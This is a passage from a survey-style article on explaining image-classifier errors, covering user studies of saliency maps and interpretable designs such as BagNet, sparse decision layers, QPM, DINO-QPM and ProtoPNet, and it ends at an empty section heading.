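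Absent evidence was also a problem in this study, as it was with the X-ray that lacked a timestamp. When the network missed a horse, the map for "horse" usually highlighted very little, and an almost empty map doesn't show what was missing, such as a clear outline of the legs.

Contrast and lighting are also hard to show on a map because they belong to the whole picture. Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. Of the features named by people with maps, 83.9% were ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or tails, compared with 54.6% for people without maps, who mentioned background and colour more often. Maps clearly changed what people noticed, which would help with an error caused by a saddle but could distract from one caused by poor lighting.

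### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the only post hoc method they tested, with the explanations of inherently interpretable models. These models were BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with examples from the training data. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all.

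In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species that most people can't identify, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also ran the two heatmap methods on ImageNet.

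| Method and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class chosen when the model was right | Correct class chosen when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
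| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see support for what one already believes. For detecting errors, the gap between the first two columns matters more than either column alone. For birds, the gap is about 5 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 18 with BagNet, 20 with ProtoPNet and 3 with ProtoTree. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM has a larger gap than BagNet, at 16 points compared with 2. These figures therefore do not show that either inherently interpretable models or heatmaps are generally better at exposing errors.

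In the distinction task, participants using Grad-CAM maps picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network had labelled the bird correctly. When the network was wrong, they picked the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing. They were better at identifying the class the network had chosen for these birds, which they did 53.6% of the time.

BagNet did worse on that question, scoring 30.0% for wrongly labelled birds, although it is designed to predict the class whose heatmap has the most activation. The heatmaps for its leading classes apparently looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye. BagNet is inherently interpretable, but it had the same problem here as a post hoc map.

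### A criticism of HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE did not show people how the prototype models reach their decisions. HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, which measure how strongly each prototype matched. They also distrust its fine-grained similarity ratings, because people may not agree on what each rating means.

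Kim, Meister and colleagues left out the scores deliberately. Their pilot studies had found that the full explanations overwhelmed people, so they kept only what they considered the most important part, the pairs of matching image regions. But ProtoPNet decides by adding up scores, so its decisions are harder to predict without them, and HIVE may have made the model look less understandable than it is.

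Davoodi and colleagues therefore ran their own test. They showed people the ten most strongly activated prototypes for an image, each with its relative confidence and a number in place of its class name. People correctly guessed the model's answer 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85% and 93% for three related models, but only 48.8% for ProtoPool, in which several classes share a prototype.

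These scores are high partly because the test nearly gave away the answer. If most of the ten prototypes, including the strongest, carry the number 37, a person can answer "37" without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only images for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. The test shows that people can follow how the evidence adds up, which they could not do with BagNet's heatmaps.

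People had more trouble seeing why the evidence was relevant. In another experiment, they judged whether each prototype showed the same thing as the image region it had matched, and they accepted only 40.4% of the matches for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for the best model. Someone investigating an error could therefore learn which match had raised the wrong class's score without seeing what the two patches had in common.

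### Clinicians and a biased model

Crowd workers know little about birds and have little reason to care whether a bird classifier is right. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians, whose jobs depend on their diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians, who worked in 13 US states, read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

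Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

This happened even though the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw bone highlighted had a good reason to doubt a prediction about the lungs or heart. Similarly, in the study with planted bugs, people noticed that maps looked odd but did not clearly reject the faulty classifier. The clinicians' result is more serious because they knew the anatomy.

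### User studies since 2025

In a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies with medical professionals, 23 of them published in 2025. The studies covered 861 clinicians, and 37 of the studies used heatmaps or related methods. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because they involved few clinicians.

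Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. This count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes benefits that came from the AI's predictions. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong. The review still lists this study among its examples of a positive effect.

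Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, and both used formats designed to make clinicians reconsider. One showed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other similar past cases. In another of the six, the researchers deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified, and the ten clinicians still followed its predictions 86% of the time.

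The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists, which it left out of its main analysis because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical attributes added. Because no saliency method produced these heatmaps, the result can't be attributed to an inaccurate one, which is the usual explanation when maps fail to help.

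In a randomised study with 118 people, counterfactual images, which are altered so that the model changes its answer, did better than LIME and LRP heatmaps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Most participants were not experts, however, and self-reported understanding may be unreliable. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an explanation better than they did.

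The newest comparison for ordinary image classifiers is small. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) compared Grad-CAM with three models that explain their decisions using parts of the image, including their own, IsoPartFormer. In a pilot study, 33 people chose a bird's true species from four candidates and predicted the model's answer.

| Method | True species chosen | True species chosen when the model was right | Model's answer predicted |
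|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

IsoPartFormer came first in every column, but Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between it and PDiscoFormer. The percentages are consistent with 99 trials per method, with the model right in about half of them. If those counts are correct, people using either Grad-CAM or IsoPartFormer found the true species in only about 30% of the trials in which the model was wrong. That is little better than guessing, and close to what HIVE found for Grad-CAM five years earlier.

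Study designs have improved unevenly. *VisionLogic* (2025) includes a control group that learns to predict a model's behavior without explanations, and tells participants to focus on what the model does instead of what they consider correct. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 people saw heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects, without knowing the target class. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still relies on 65 graduate students' ratings of whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification.

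Some researchers now replace the people with language models, which read the explanations and predict a classifier's answers. This is cheaper, but it brings back the problem of prior knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that what the language model already knows about the task can influence its predictions more than the explanation does. Hiding the class names doesn't fully solve this, because an explanation can then score well by helping the language model work out the hidden names.

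The most encouraging recent result comes from document question answering rather than classification. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a model that marks the evidence for its answers. Participants reliably told its right answers from its wrong ones, and they could often recover the right answer from the marked evidence alone. The marked region of a document can contain the answer itself, so a reader can check it against the question, but a highlighted ear in a photo of a fox doesn't tell the reader that the animal is a kit fox.

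## Models whose class score is a readable sum

A saliency map can misdescribe a classifier because a separate procedure produces the map after training. Rudin instead proposes models that provide their own explanations. If a classifier computes its score for "eel" by adding five numbers, those numbers accurately explain the score because the classifier used them to compute it.

This guarantee covers only the readable steps. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes models whose full calculation a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, from models a person can follow only in part. The image classifiers in this section are all only partly readable, because a neural network with millions of weights turns the pixels into features before the readable part begins.

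By this standard, even an ordinary ResNet-50 has a readable last step, since each logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. In practice, people learn little from it because the sum has 2,048 terms for every class, and a value in the last feature maps can depend on most of the image, so its position doesn't show which pixels produced it. BagNet addresses the position problem, and sparse decision layers reduce the number of terms.

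### Scoring each patch alone

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, made BagNet by replacing many of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters. Each 3 × 3 filter widens the area of the image that later values depend on, so with fewer of them, each value in the last feature maps depends only on a small square patch. They trained versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide.

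The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer turns those into a score for every class. BagNet then averages each class's scores over all the patches. If $s_c(x_p)$ is the score of patch $x_p$ for class $c$, and there are $N$ patches, the logit is

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} s_c(x_p)$$

A class activation map adds up in the same way, but BagNet's $s_c(x_p)$ depends only on the patch. Changing several parts of a picture that lie more than a patch's width apart therefore changes the logit by the sum of the changes that each part would cause alone. Brendel and Bethge point out the odd consequence that five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because it does not require a frame and a saddle as well.

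BagNet labelled an image of a miniskirt "book jacket" because of some prominent lettering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image has 100 patches. Ten contain letters, and each scores 12 for "book jacket" and 0 for "miniskirt". Twenty contain the skirt, and each scores 1 for "book jacket" and 5 for "miniskirt". The rest score 0 for both. The logits are the averages over all patches, 1.4 for "book jacket" and 1.0 for "miniskirt". The letters put "book jacket" ahead by 1.2, and the skirt reduces that lead by 0.8. If we replace the letters with plain cloth that scores 0 for both classes, the "book jacket" logit falls to 0.2 and the label becomes correct. We can work this out without running the network again because the skirt patches keep their scores. In an ordinary network, removing the letters might also change the skirt's contribution.

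The other errors in the paper's analysis are also easy to follow. Brendel and Bethge showed BagNet's heatmaps and strongest patches for the true and predicted classes of four images that both BagNet and VGG-16 had misclassified. BagNet labelled a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of pieces of green cucumber with apple-like edges. Patches from a picture of a thimble resembled a gas mask in isolation, and a green blanket had a texture like guacamole.

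Among validation images that belonged to other classes, the patches BagNet scored highest for "book jacket" included text on T-shirts and websites, and those for "handheld computer" included typewriter keys. For "tench", a large fish, BagNet often relied on fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up.

These patches are better evidence than the enlarged details from Poly-CAM maps, such as the patch that looked like a strawberry. VGG-16's score may have depended on the surroundings that the mask removed, whereas BagNet scored the cucumber patch without any surroundings. But the strongest patches can still be an incomplete explanation, because the number of patches that favour a class may matter more than the strength of a few. In one test, setting every patch score to either 0 or 1 lowered BagNet's accuracy by only three or four percentage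 points at the best thresholds. The HIVE study suggested that people also find it hard to add up such heatmaps by eye.

The sum doesn't explain why a patch scored as it did, because a deep network still produces each patch's score. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how the model combines evidence from patches. The cucumber may have scored as an apple because of its colour, its curved edge or both. Recolouring it would help separate these possibilities, as painting the ears would with the two "fox" models.

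BagNet's heatmaps also explain only its own errors, although they may give useful hints about other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest and measured a ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class. It fell to 0.26 with heatmaps from the 17-pixel BagNet, but only to 0.38 with DeepLIFT, the best of four post hoc methods applied to the ResNet-50 itself. The two models evidently rely on many of the same parts of an image, but they may still make a particular mistake for different reasons.

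### A shorter list of features

A sparse decision layer sets most of the weights in the final sum to zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of a trained network and fitted a new last layer to them. For a list of weights $\beta$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\text{error}(\beta) + \lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \alpha\sum_i |\beta_i|\Big)$$

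The absolute-value term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features in use. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

A list of the ten largest weights for each class describes the sparse model quite well but leaves out much of what a model with the ordinary layer uses. Wong and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's accuracy with all its features and then with only the top ten for each class. With the ordinary layer, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With the sparse layer, it fell from 72.2% to 69.8%.

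To explain an error, they score each feature by how much it favoured the predicted class $p$ over the true class $t$:

$$\gamma_i = (w_{ip} - w_{it})\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's value for the image, and $w_{ip}$ and $w_{it}$ are its weights for the two classes. This is the same subtraction that produces a difference map, applied to features instead of image locations. For over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero produced the correct label.

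Wong and colleagues then asked whether people could see what had triggered that feature, using a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, in which a single feature accounted for 26% of the errors. Crowd workers saw some of these misclassified images without class names, each with two synthetic pictures. One picture showed the pattern that most strongly activated the top feature for the true class. The other showed the pattern for the feature behind the error or, as a control, for a random feature. The workers judged that the pattern for the feature behind the error was present in 70.7% of the images and matched the image better than the true class's pattern in 60.1%. For random features, the figures were 16.6% and 10.6%.

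This is good evidence that the features behind these errors often correspond to something visible. But it covers only errors that one feature could account for, and people can see that an image resembles a synthetic picture without knowing what the feature detects. The network was also unusual. Wong and colleagues chose it because synthetic pictures made from ordinarily trained networks are often hard to interpret, and with its sparse layer it was only 57.65% accurate.

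### Five features per class

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (*QPM*; Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes the sum much shorter by keeping only 50 of a network's features and giving every class exactly five of them. Each weight is either 0 or 1, and there are no biases, so a class's score is the sum of its five feature values.

An optimisation program chooses the features and assigns them to classes in one step. Let $s_d$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $d$, and let $w_{cd}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it. The program maximises

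$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

The number $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between feature $d$ and class $c$ in the training images, $r_{dd'}$ penalises keeping two similar features, and $b_d$ favours features that respond in a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. Norrenbrock and colleagues then train the network further with the assignments fixed, so the features adapt to the classes that share them. Because 200 bird species share 50 features, a feature can't easily become a detector for one species.

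Similar classes often end up with nearly the same list. For two classes with feature sets $S_p$ and $S_t$, everything they share cancels:

$$z_p - z_t = \sum_{d \in S_p \setminus S_t} f_d \;-\; \sum_{d \in S_t \setminus S_p} f_d$$

The first sum covers the features that only class $p$ uses, and the second covers those that only class $t$ uses. In one QPM, "Doberman" and "Rottweiler" differ only in a feature for the head. The model labelled one Doberman "Rottweiler" when its head was out of view, and Norrenbrock and colleagues call such errors predictable. Another QPM separates bronzed from shiny cowbirds by the bronzed cowbird's red eye, and sometimes misclassifies bronzed cowbirds when the eye isn't visible.

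In the list, a low value for the Doberman's head feature shows directly that the head is missing, which is hard to see in a heatmap. But the list is better at explaining why the model couldn't tell the breeds apart than why it answered "Rottweiler". With no head in the picture, both head features are presumably weak, and the label depends on which is slightly stronger.

### Two blackbirds

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, April 2026) applies the same design to DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and adds a small network that turns DINOv2's list of numbers for each image patch into new features. The model averages each feature over all the patches, and each class score is again the sum of five of the 50 features, each with a weight of 1.

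Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird responds at the beak, whose shape birdwatchers also use to identify the species. Suppose the model labels a Brewer's blackbird "rusty blackbird", with these invented feature values:

| Feature | Value | Counts towards "Brewer's" | Counts towards "rusty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
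| Shared feature 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shared feature 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared feature 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brewer's own feature (beak) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rusty's own feature | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The shared features supply 9.0 of the 9.9 points for "rusty blackbird", so a heatmap for that class would mostly show evidence that counts equally for both species. Only the remaining 0.9 points for "rusty blackbird" and 0.4 for the other species affect the choice between them, and they give "rusty blackbird" its lead of 0.5.

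Comparing feature values with their typical levels can show which class's score caused the error. Suppose that in photographs of Brewer's blackbirds that the model labels correctly, the beak feature averages 2.0 and the rusty blackbird's own feature averages 0.8, so "Brewer's" normally leads by 1.2. In the misclassified photograph it trails by 0.5, a change of 1.7, and the weak beak feature accounts for 1.6 of that. The next step is to check whether a leaf covers the beak or the bird is facing the camera. If the beak is in plain view, the cause of the low value is in the network that computes the feature and can't be found from the sum.

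### Failures among kingfishers and flycatchers

Zimmermann and colleagues show a few photographs of green kingfishers that both DINO-QPM and a comparison model misclassified. The comparison model uses the same DINOv2 patches but has an ordinary last layer. They mark DINO-QPM's features for the true and predicted species on the bird, each in its own colour, and show a Grad-CAM map for the comparison model. They conclude that the map "provides no meaningful insight" into the errors, whereas DINO-QPM reveals the source of the confusion. One of the photographs appears to have the wrong reference label.

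They based this verdict on their own reading of a few pictures. They didn't ask other people to explain the errors, or change the marked parts to see whether the label changed. The comparison also favours DINO-QPM, because each photograph has only one Grad-CAM map but has DINO-QPM's features for both species. A Grad-CAM difference map between the two species would have made the comparison fairer.

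The least flycatcher is a harder case, because the comparison model was right and DINO-QPM was wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the comparison model got the answer from poorly grounded cues, and that DINO-QPM made the mistake because it does not use such shortcuts. That is possible, but the only evidence they show for the shortcuts is a Grad-CAM map, the kind of explanation they dismiss for the kingfishers. Perhaps five features were too few to separate several very similar flycatchers. Blurring the background and running the comparison model again would help decide between these explanations.

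### What the features mean

The strongest objection to all these models is that the terms of the sum are unnamed features from an opaque network. A person has to look at where a feature responds and decide that it means, for example, "beak". Wong and colleagues interpreted features using LIME and synthetic pictures, which are both post hoc methods. The doubts about post hoc explanations then apply to the features instead of the classes, though there are far fewer things to interpret.

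A feature can also have several meanings. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that their red-eye feature responded strongly to red eyes when they compared only bronzed and shiny cowbirds. Across all 200 species it was much less specific, because it also detected other things in less similar birds. They suggest that QPM's features tend to have one meaning among similar classes and several overall, but they tested this on a single feature and call the evidence anecdotal. If they are right, the name "red eye" would be reliable for explaining confusions between cowbirds, which are the errors people most need help with, but could mislead someone about why the model took a crow for a cowbird.

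A feature's position is also less certain in DINO-QPM than in BagNet, because a transformer's patches influence one another. A feature that responds at the beak may depend on the rest of the bird or on the background. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the patches need this context. The largest version of DINOv2 they tried was less accurate than the medium one (86.5% against 88.3%), and its patches were much less similar to DINOv2's summary of the whole image.

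They also report that 95.0% of DINO-QPM's total map value falls on the bird or just beside it, compared with 32.7% for the comparison model. They call this measure "plausibility" in the main paper, but a table in the supplement lists the same figures as "faithfulness". "Plausibility" fits better because the measure shows that the model's features respond where people expect them to, which a training penalty on scattered responses encouraged. It does not show whether the beak feature depends on the beak alone.

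### Does a readable sum cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Part of the argument is that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. For images, where deep networks have a large advantage, Rudin claims only that "some forms of interpretability" are possible without losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues later state more confidently that interpretable networks match black boxes even on the most difficult image benchmarks, although they concede that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

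The table compares the readable models with ordinary networks from the same papers.

| Readable model | Images | Its accuracy | Comparison model | Comparison accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches (2019) | ImageNet, true class among the top five | 87.6% | VGG-16 | 90.1% |
| Sparse decision layer (2021) | ImageNet | 72.2% | ResNet-50 | 74.0% |
| QPM (2025) | ImageNet | 74.2% | ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
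| QPM (2025) | Birds, cropped | 85.1% | ResNet-50 | 86.6% |
| QPM (2025) | Cars | 91.8% | ResNet-50 | 92.1% |
| DINO-QPM (2026) | Birds, uncropped | 88.3% | Linear layer on DINOv2 | 87.9% |
| DINO-QPM (2026) | Cars | 94.0% | Linear layer on DINOv2 | 91.7% |

BagNet's loss of accuracy is now mainly of historical interest, because more recent models lose at most about two points. DINO-QPM is more accurate than its comparison model, but that model is a single linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the image, while DINO-QPM adds a four-layer network. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that DINOv2's developers reported a higher accuracy for a linear layer that used more of the transformer's outputs. They tested DINO-QPM only on birds and cars, not on ImageNet, where QPM's loss was largest.

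Comparing DINO-QPM with the comparison model from the kingfisher analysis is a fairer test of the short sum, because that model has the same added network but an ordinary last layer. It reached 78.1% on birds and 92.9% on cars, both lower than DINO-QPM. However, DINO-QPM had extra training with the penalty on scattered responses, and its accuracy rose with the strength of that penalty, so the difference can't all be attributed to the short sum.

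Even with these reservations, limiting the final sum to five features appears to reduce accuracy very little. This supports Rudin's claim, but for a fairly weak form of interpretability. The loss may be small because the opaque network beneath the sum can adapt its features to the five-feature limit. Constraining the features themselves seems to reduce accuracy more. When Brendel and Bethge reduced BagNet's patches from 33 to 17 pixels, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 80.5%.

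## Models that compare with examples or name concepts

A reader of a QPM's five-feature sum still has to work out what each feature detects. Prototype models try to make this easier by pairing each term of the sum with a training image. Concept bottleneck models name each term, for example "red wing" or "bone spur".

### A score sheet of resemblances

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the starting point for most later prototype models. Its first part is an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid with a list of up to 512 numbers at each position. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each class, so a model for 200 bird species has 2,000.

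To classify an image, ProtoPNet looks for the place that best matches each prototype. If $z_u$ is the list at place $u$ and $p_j$ is prototype $j$, the similarity is

$$g_j = \max_u \,\ln\frac{\|z_u - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z_u - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the two lists are identical. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 in the formula.

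The logit for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. A later step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on ruling out other species. In the finished model, a class's logit is roughly the sum of the similarities to its own ten prototypes.

Partway through training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers that the network computes for any patch of a training image from the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to a single training patch, which the software can display. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the score sheet showed a similarity of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing, each beside the matching training patch.

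Chen, Rudin and colleagues argue that class activation maps show only which parts of an image a network focuses on, while ProtoPNet also shows what those parts resemble. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same type. With VGG-19, it was more accurate, at 78.0% against 75.1%.

### Reading an error from the score sheet

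Suppose ProtoPNet mislabels a clay-colored sparrow as a Brewer's sparrow. The table uses invented numbers, three prototypes per class instead of ten, and a weight of 1 for each class's own prototypes. The last column gives the average similarity for correctly labeled photographs of clay-colored sparrows.

| Prototype | This photograph | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored: head | 1.2 | 4.0 |
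| Clay-colored: wing | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Clay-colored: breast | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Sum for "clay-colored sparrow" | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Brewer's: head | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Brewer's: wing | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Brewer's: breast | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Sum for "Brewer's sparrow" | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The right class normally leads by 4.0, but here it trails by 1.0, a change of 5.0. The weak match with the clay-colored head accounts for 2.8 of that, and the unusually strong match with the Brewer's wing accounts for 1.8. Restoring either match to its usual value would correct the label.

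A reader can now compare two pairs of pictures. If a blade of grass covers the bird's head, that explains the low head score. If the wing lies in shadow and the training patch shows a dull brown wing, that suggests why the wing matched the wrong species. A saliency map alone for "Brewer's sparrow" might highlight the wing, but it would not provide a picture to compare it with or indicate that the head should have counted for more.

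This reading assumes that patches with high similarity scores look alike to a person and that the software shows the right patches. Researchers have challenged both assumptions.

### Similar to the network, different to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers inside the network, and that two patches can have similar lists without sharing anything a person would notice.

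They first tested this by adding crafted noise to a correctly labelled photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. The noise changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a program chose the changes to lower the prototype's similarity to the head and raise its similarity to the stomach. People could not see the noise and the label stayed correct, but the model matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head.

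Natural photographs do not contain noise designed for this purpose, so the test shows that such matches can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. In their other experiment, which is closer to ordinary practice, the researchers compressed the images of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when training data comes from several sources, and trained new models. When they gave these models an uncompressed test image of one of those species, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked almost the same to people.

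This could produce a very confusing error. If an uncompressed photograph of such a species gets the wrong label, the score sheet will correctly show a weak match with the species' head, but the two heads will look alike to the reader. Like the maps of the two "fox" models, the score sheet leaves out the feature that mattered, which here is the missing compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototype models but do not reject them, because they say the models usually reach decisions that people can follow. Training on altered images made the models more robust but less accurate.

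### Misplaced pictures of a match

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet stretches a 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores over the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. The result has the same weakness as a Grad-CAM map, because a value in the grid may depend on pixels far outside its square.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the displayed pixels were the ones that produced the match. They blacked out up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels the display ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, an average of 95% remained in bird test images. Blacking out random pixels left 98%, so the display was hardly better than chance. With prototype relevance propagation (PRP), a version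 of LRP adapted to these models, 65% remained.

They also counted the patches that seemed to show only background, defined as those with less than 5% of their area on the bird.

| Model | Prototypes, stretched grid | Prototypes, PRP | Test patches, stretched grid | Test patches, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
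| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |

In one ProtoTree explanation, the usual display suggested that the model was comparing tree branches, but PRP showed that it was also using the bird. Someone investigating an error might have blamed the background and needlessly collected new training photographs. The problem was much milder for ProtoPNet, partly because the researchers had cropped its images to the bird, leaving less background to highlight by mistake.

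The 0.5% figure is only partly reassuring, because a patch that is 90% background would still count as showing the bird, and the result depends on trusting PRP, which is itself a post hoc saliency method. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype models built on convolutional networks are "currently not inherently self-explainable". That seems a little harsh, since the sum of similarities is exact regardless of where the matches lie. But a reader who wants to know which pixels raised the score for the wrong class still needs a saliency map, which may itself be inaccurate.

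### Several pictures for one prototype

Even a well-placed pair of patches may not show whether the model compared their color, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which shows several training patches for each prototype so that the reader can look for what they have in common. Each prototype is a ball with a center and a radius instead of a single point. Every patch whose list of numbers falls inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so the software can show any of them as an equally good example.

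For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed one patch with a red throat. A similar prototype in ProtoConcepts contained some patches with red throats and others with gray throats, so it seemed to represent the head and its transition to a white breast more than the red color. A reader who saw only the ProtoPNet patch could have wrongly concluded that the red color mattered most.

Ma and colleagues tested both models' explanations on crowd workers, using ten bird photographs. The workers saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes, without the scores, and guessed which of the two it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet (p = 0.003). The ProtoPNet result was not significantly better than chance. The two models classified birds with about the same accuracy.

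This test is relevant because the two leading classes are often the ones a classifier confuses, and the improvement is real but modest. However, the test used only ten photographs, and the workers predicted the model's choice without having to explain an error. They also did not see the scores, which are the part of the explanation that people can most easily add up and which Davoodi and colleagues had included in their test.

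Changing the image can also show what a prototype responds to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a method that measures how much different visual characteristics matter to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes. If changing the hue lowers the similarity much more than changing the shape does, the match depended mainly on color. This method would distinguish the two "fox" models, even though their maps could not.

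*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype models and lists further repairs. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, and ProtoPFaith replaces the stretched grid with the kind of credit SHAP calculates. ProtoPDebug lets users flag prototypes that represent a spurious cue and trains the model not to learn them again. In one example, a model for skin lesions had learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. If such a model labelled a cancer "benign" because of a coloured patch, its score sheet would make the reason unusually clear.

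Elhadri and colleagues find that prototype models have not become a competitive alternative to post hoc explanations, and they say the main problem is the quality and number of the prototypes. Retraining the same model can produce different prototypes, and researchers don't agree on how to evaluate the explanations. Viewers who are shown more pictures as an explanation must also decide for themselves what the pictures have in common.

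### Naming the attributes first

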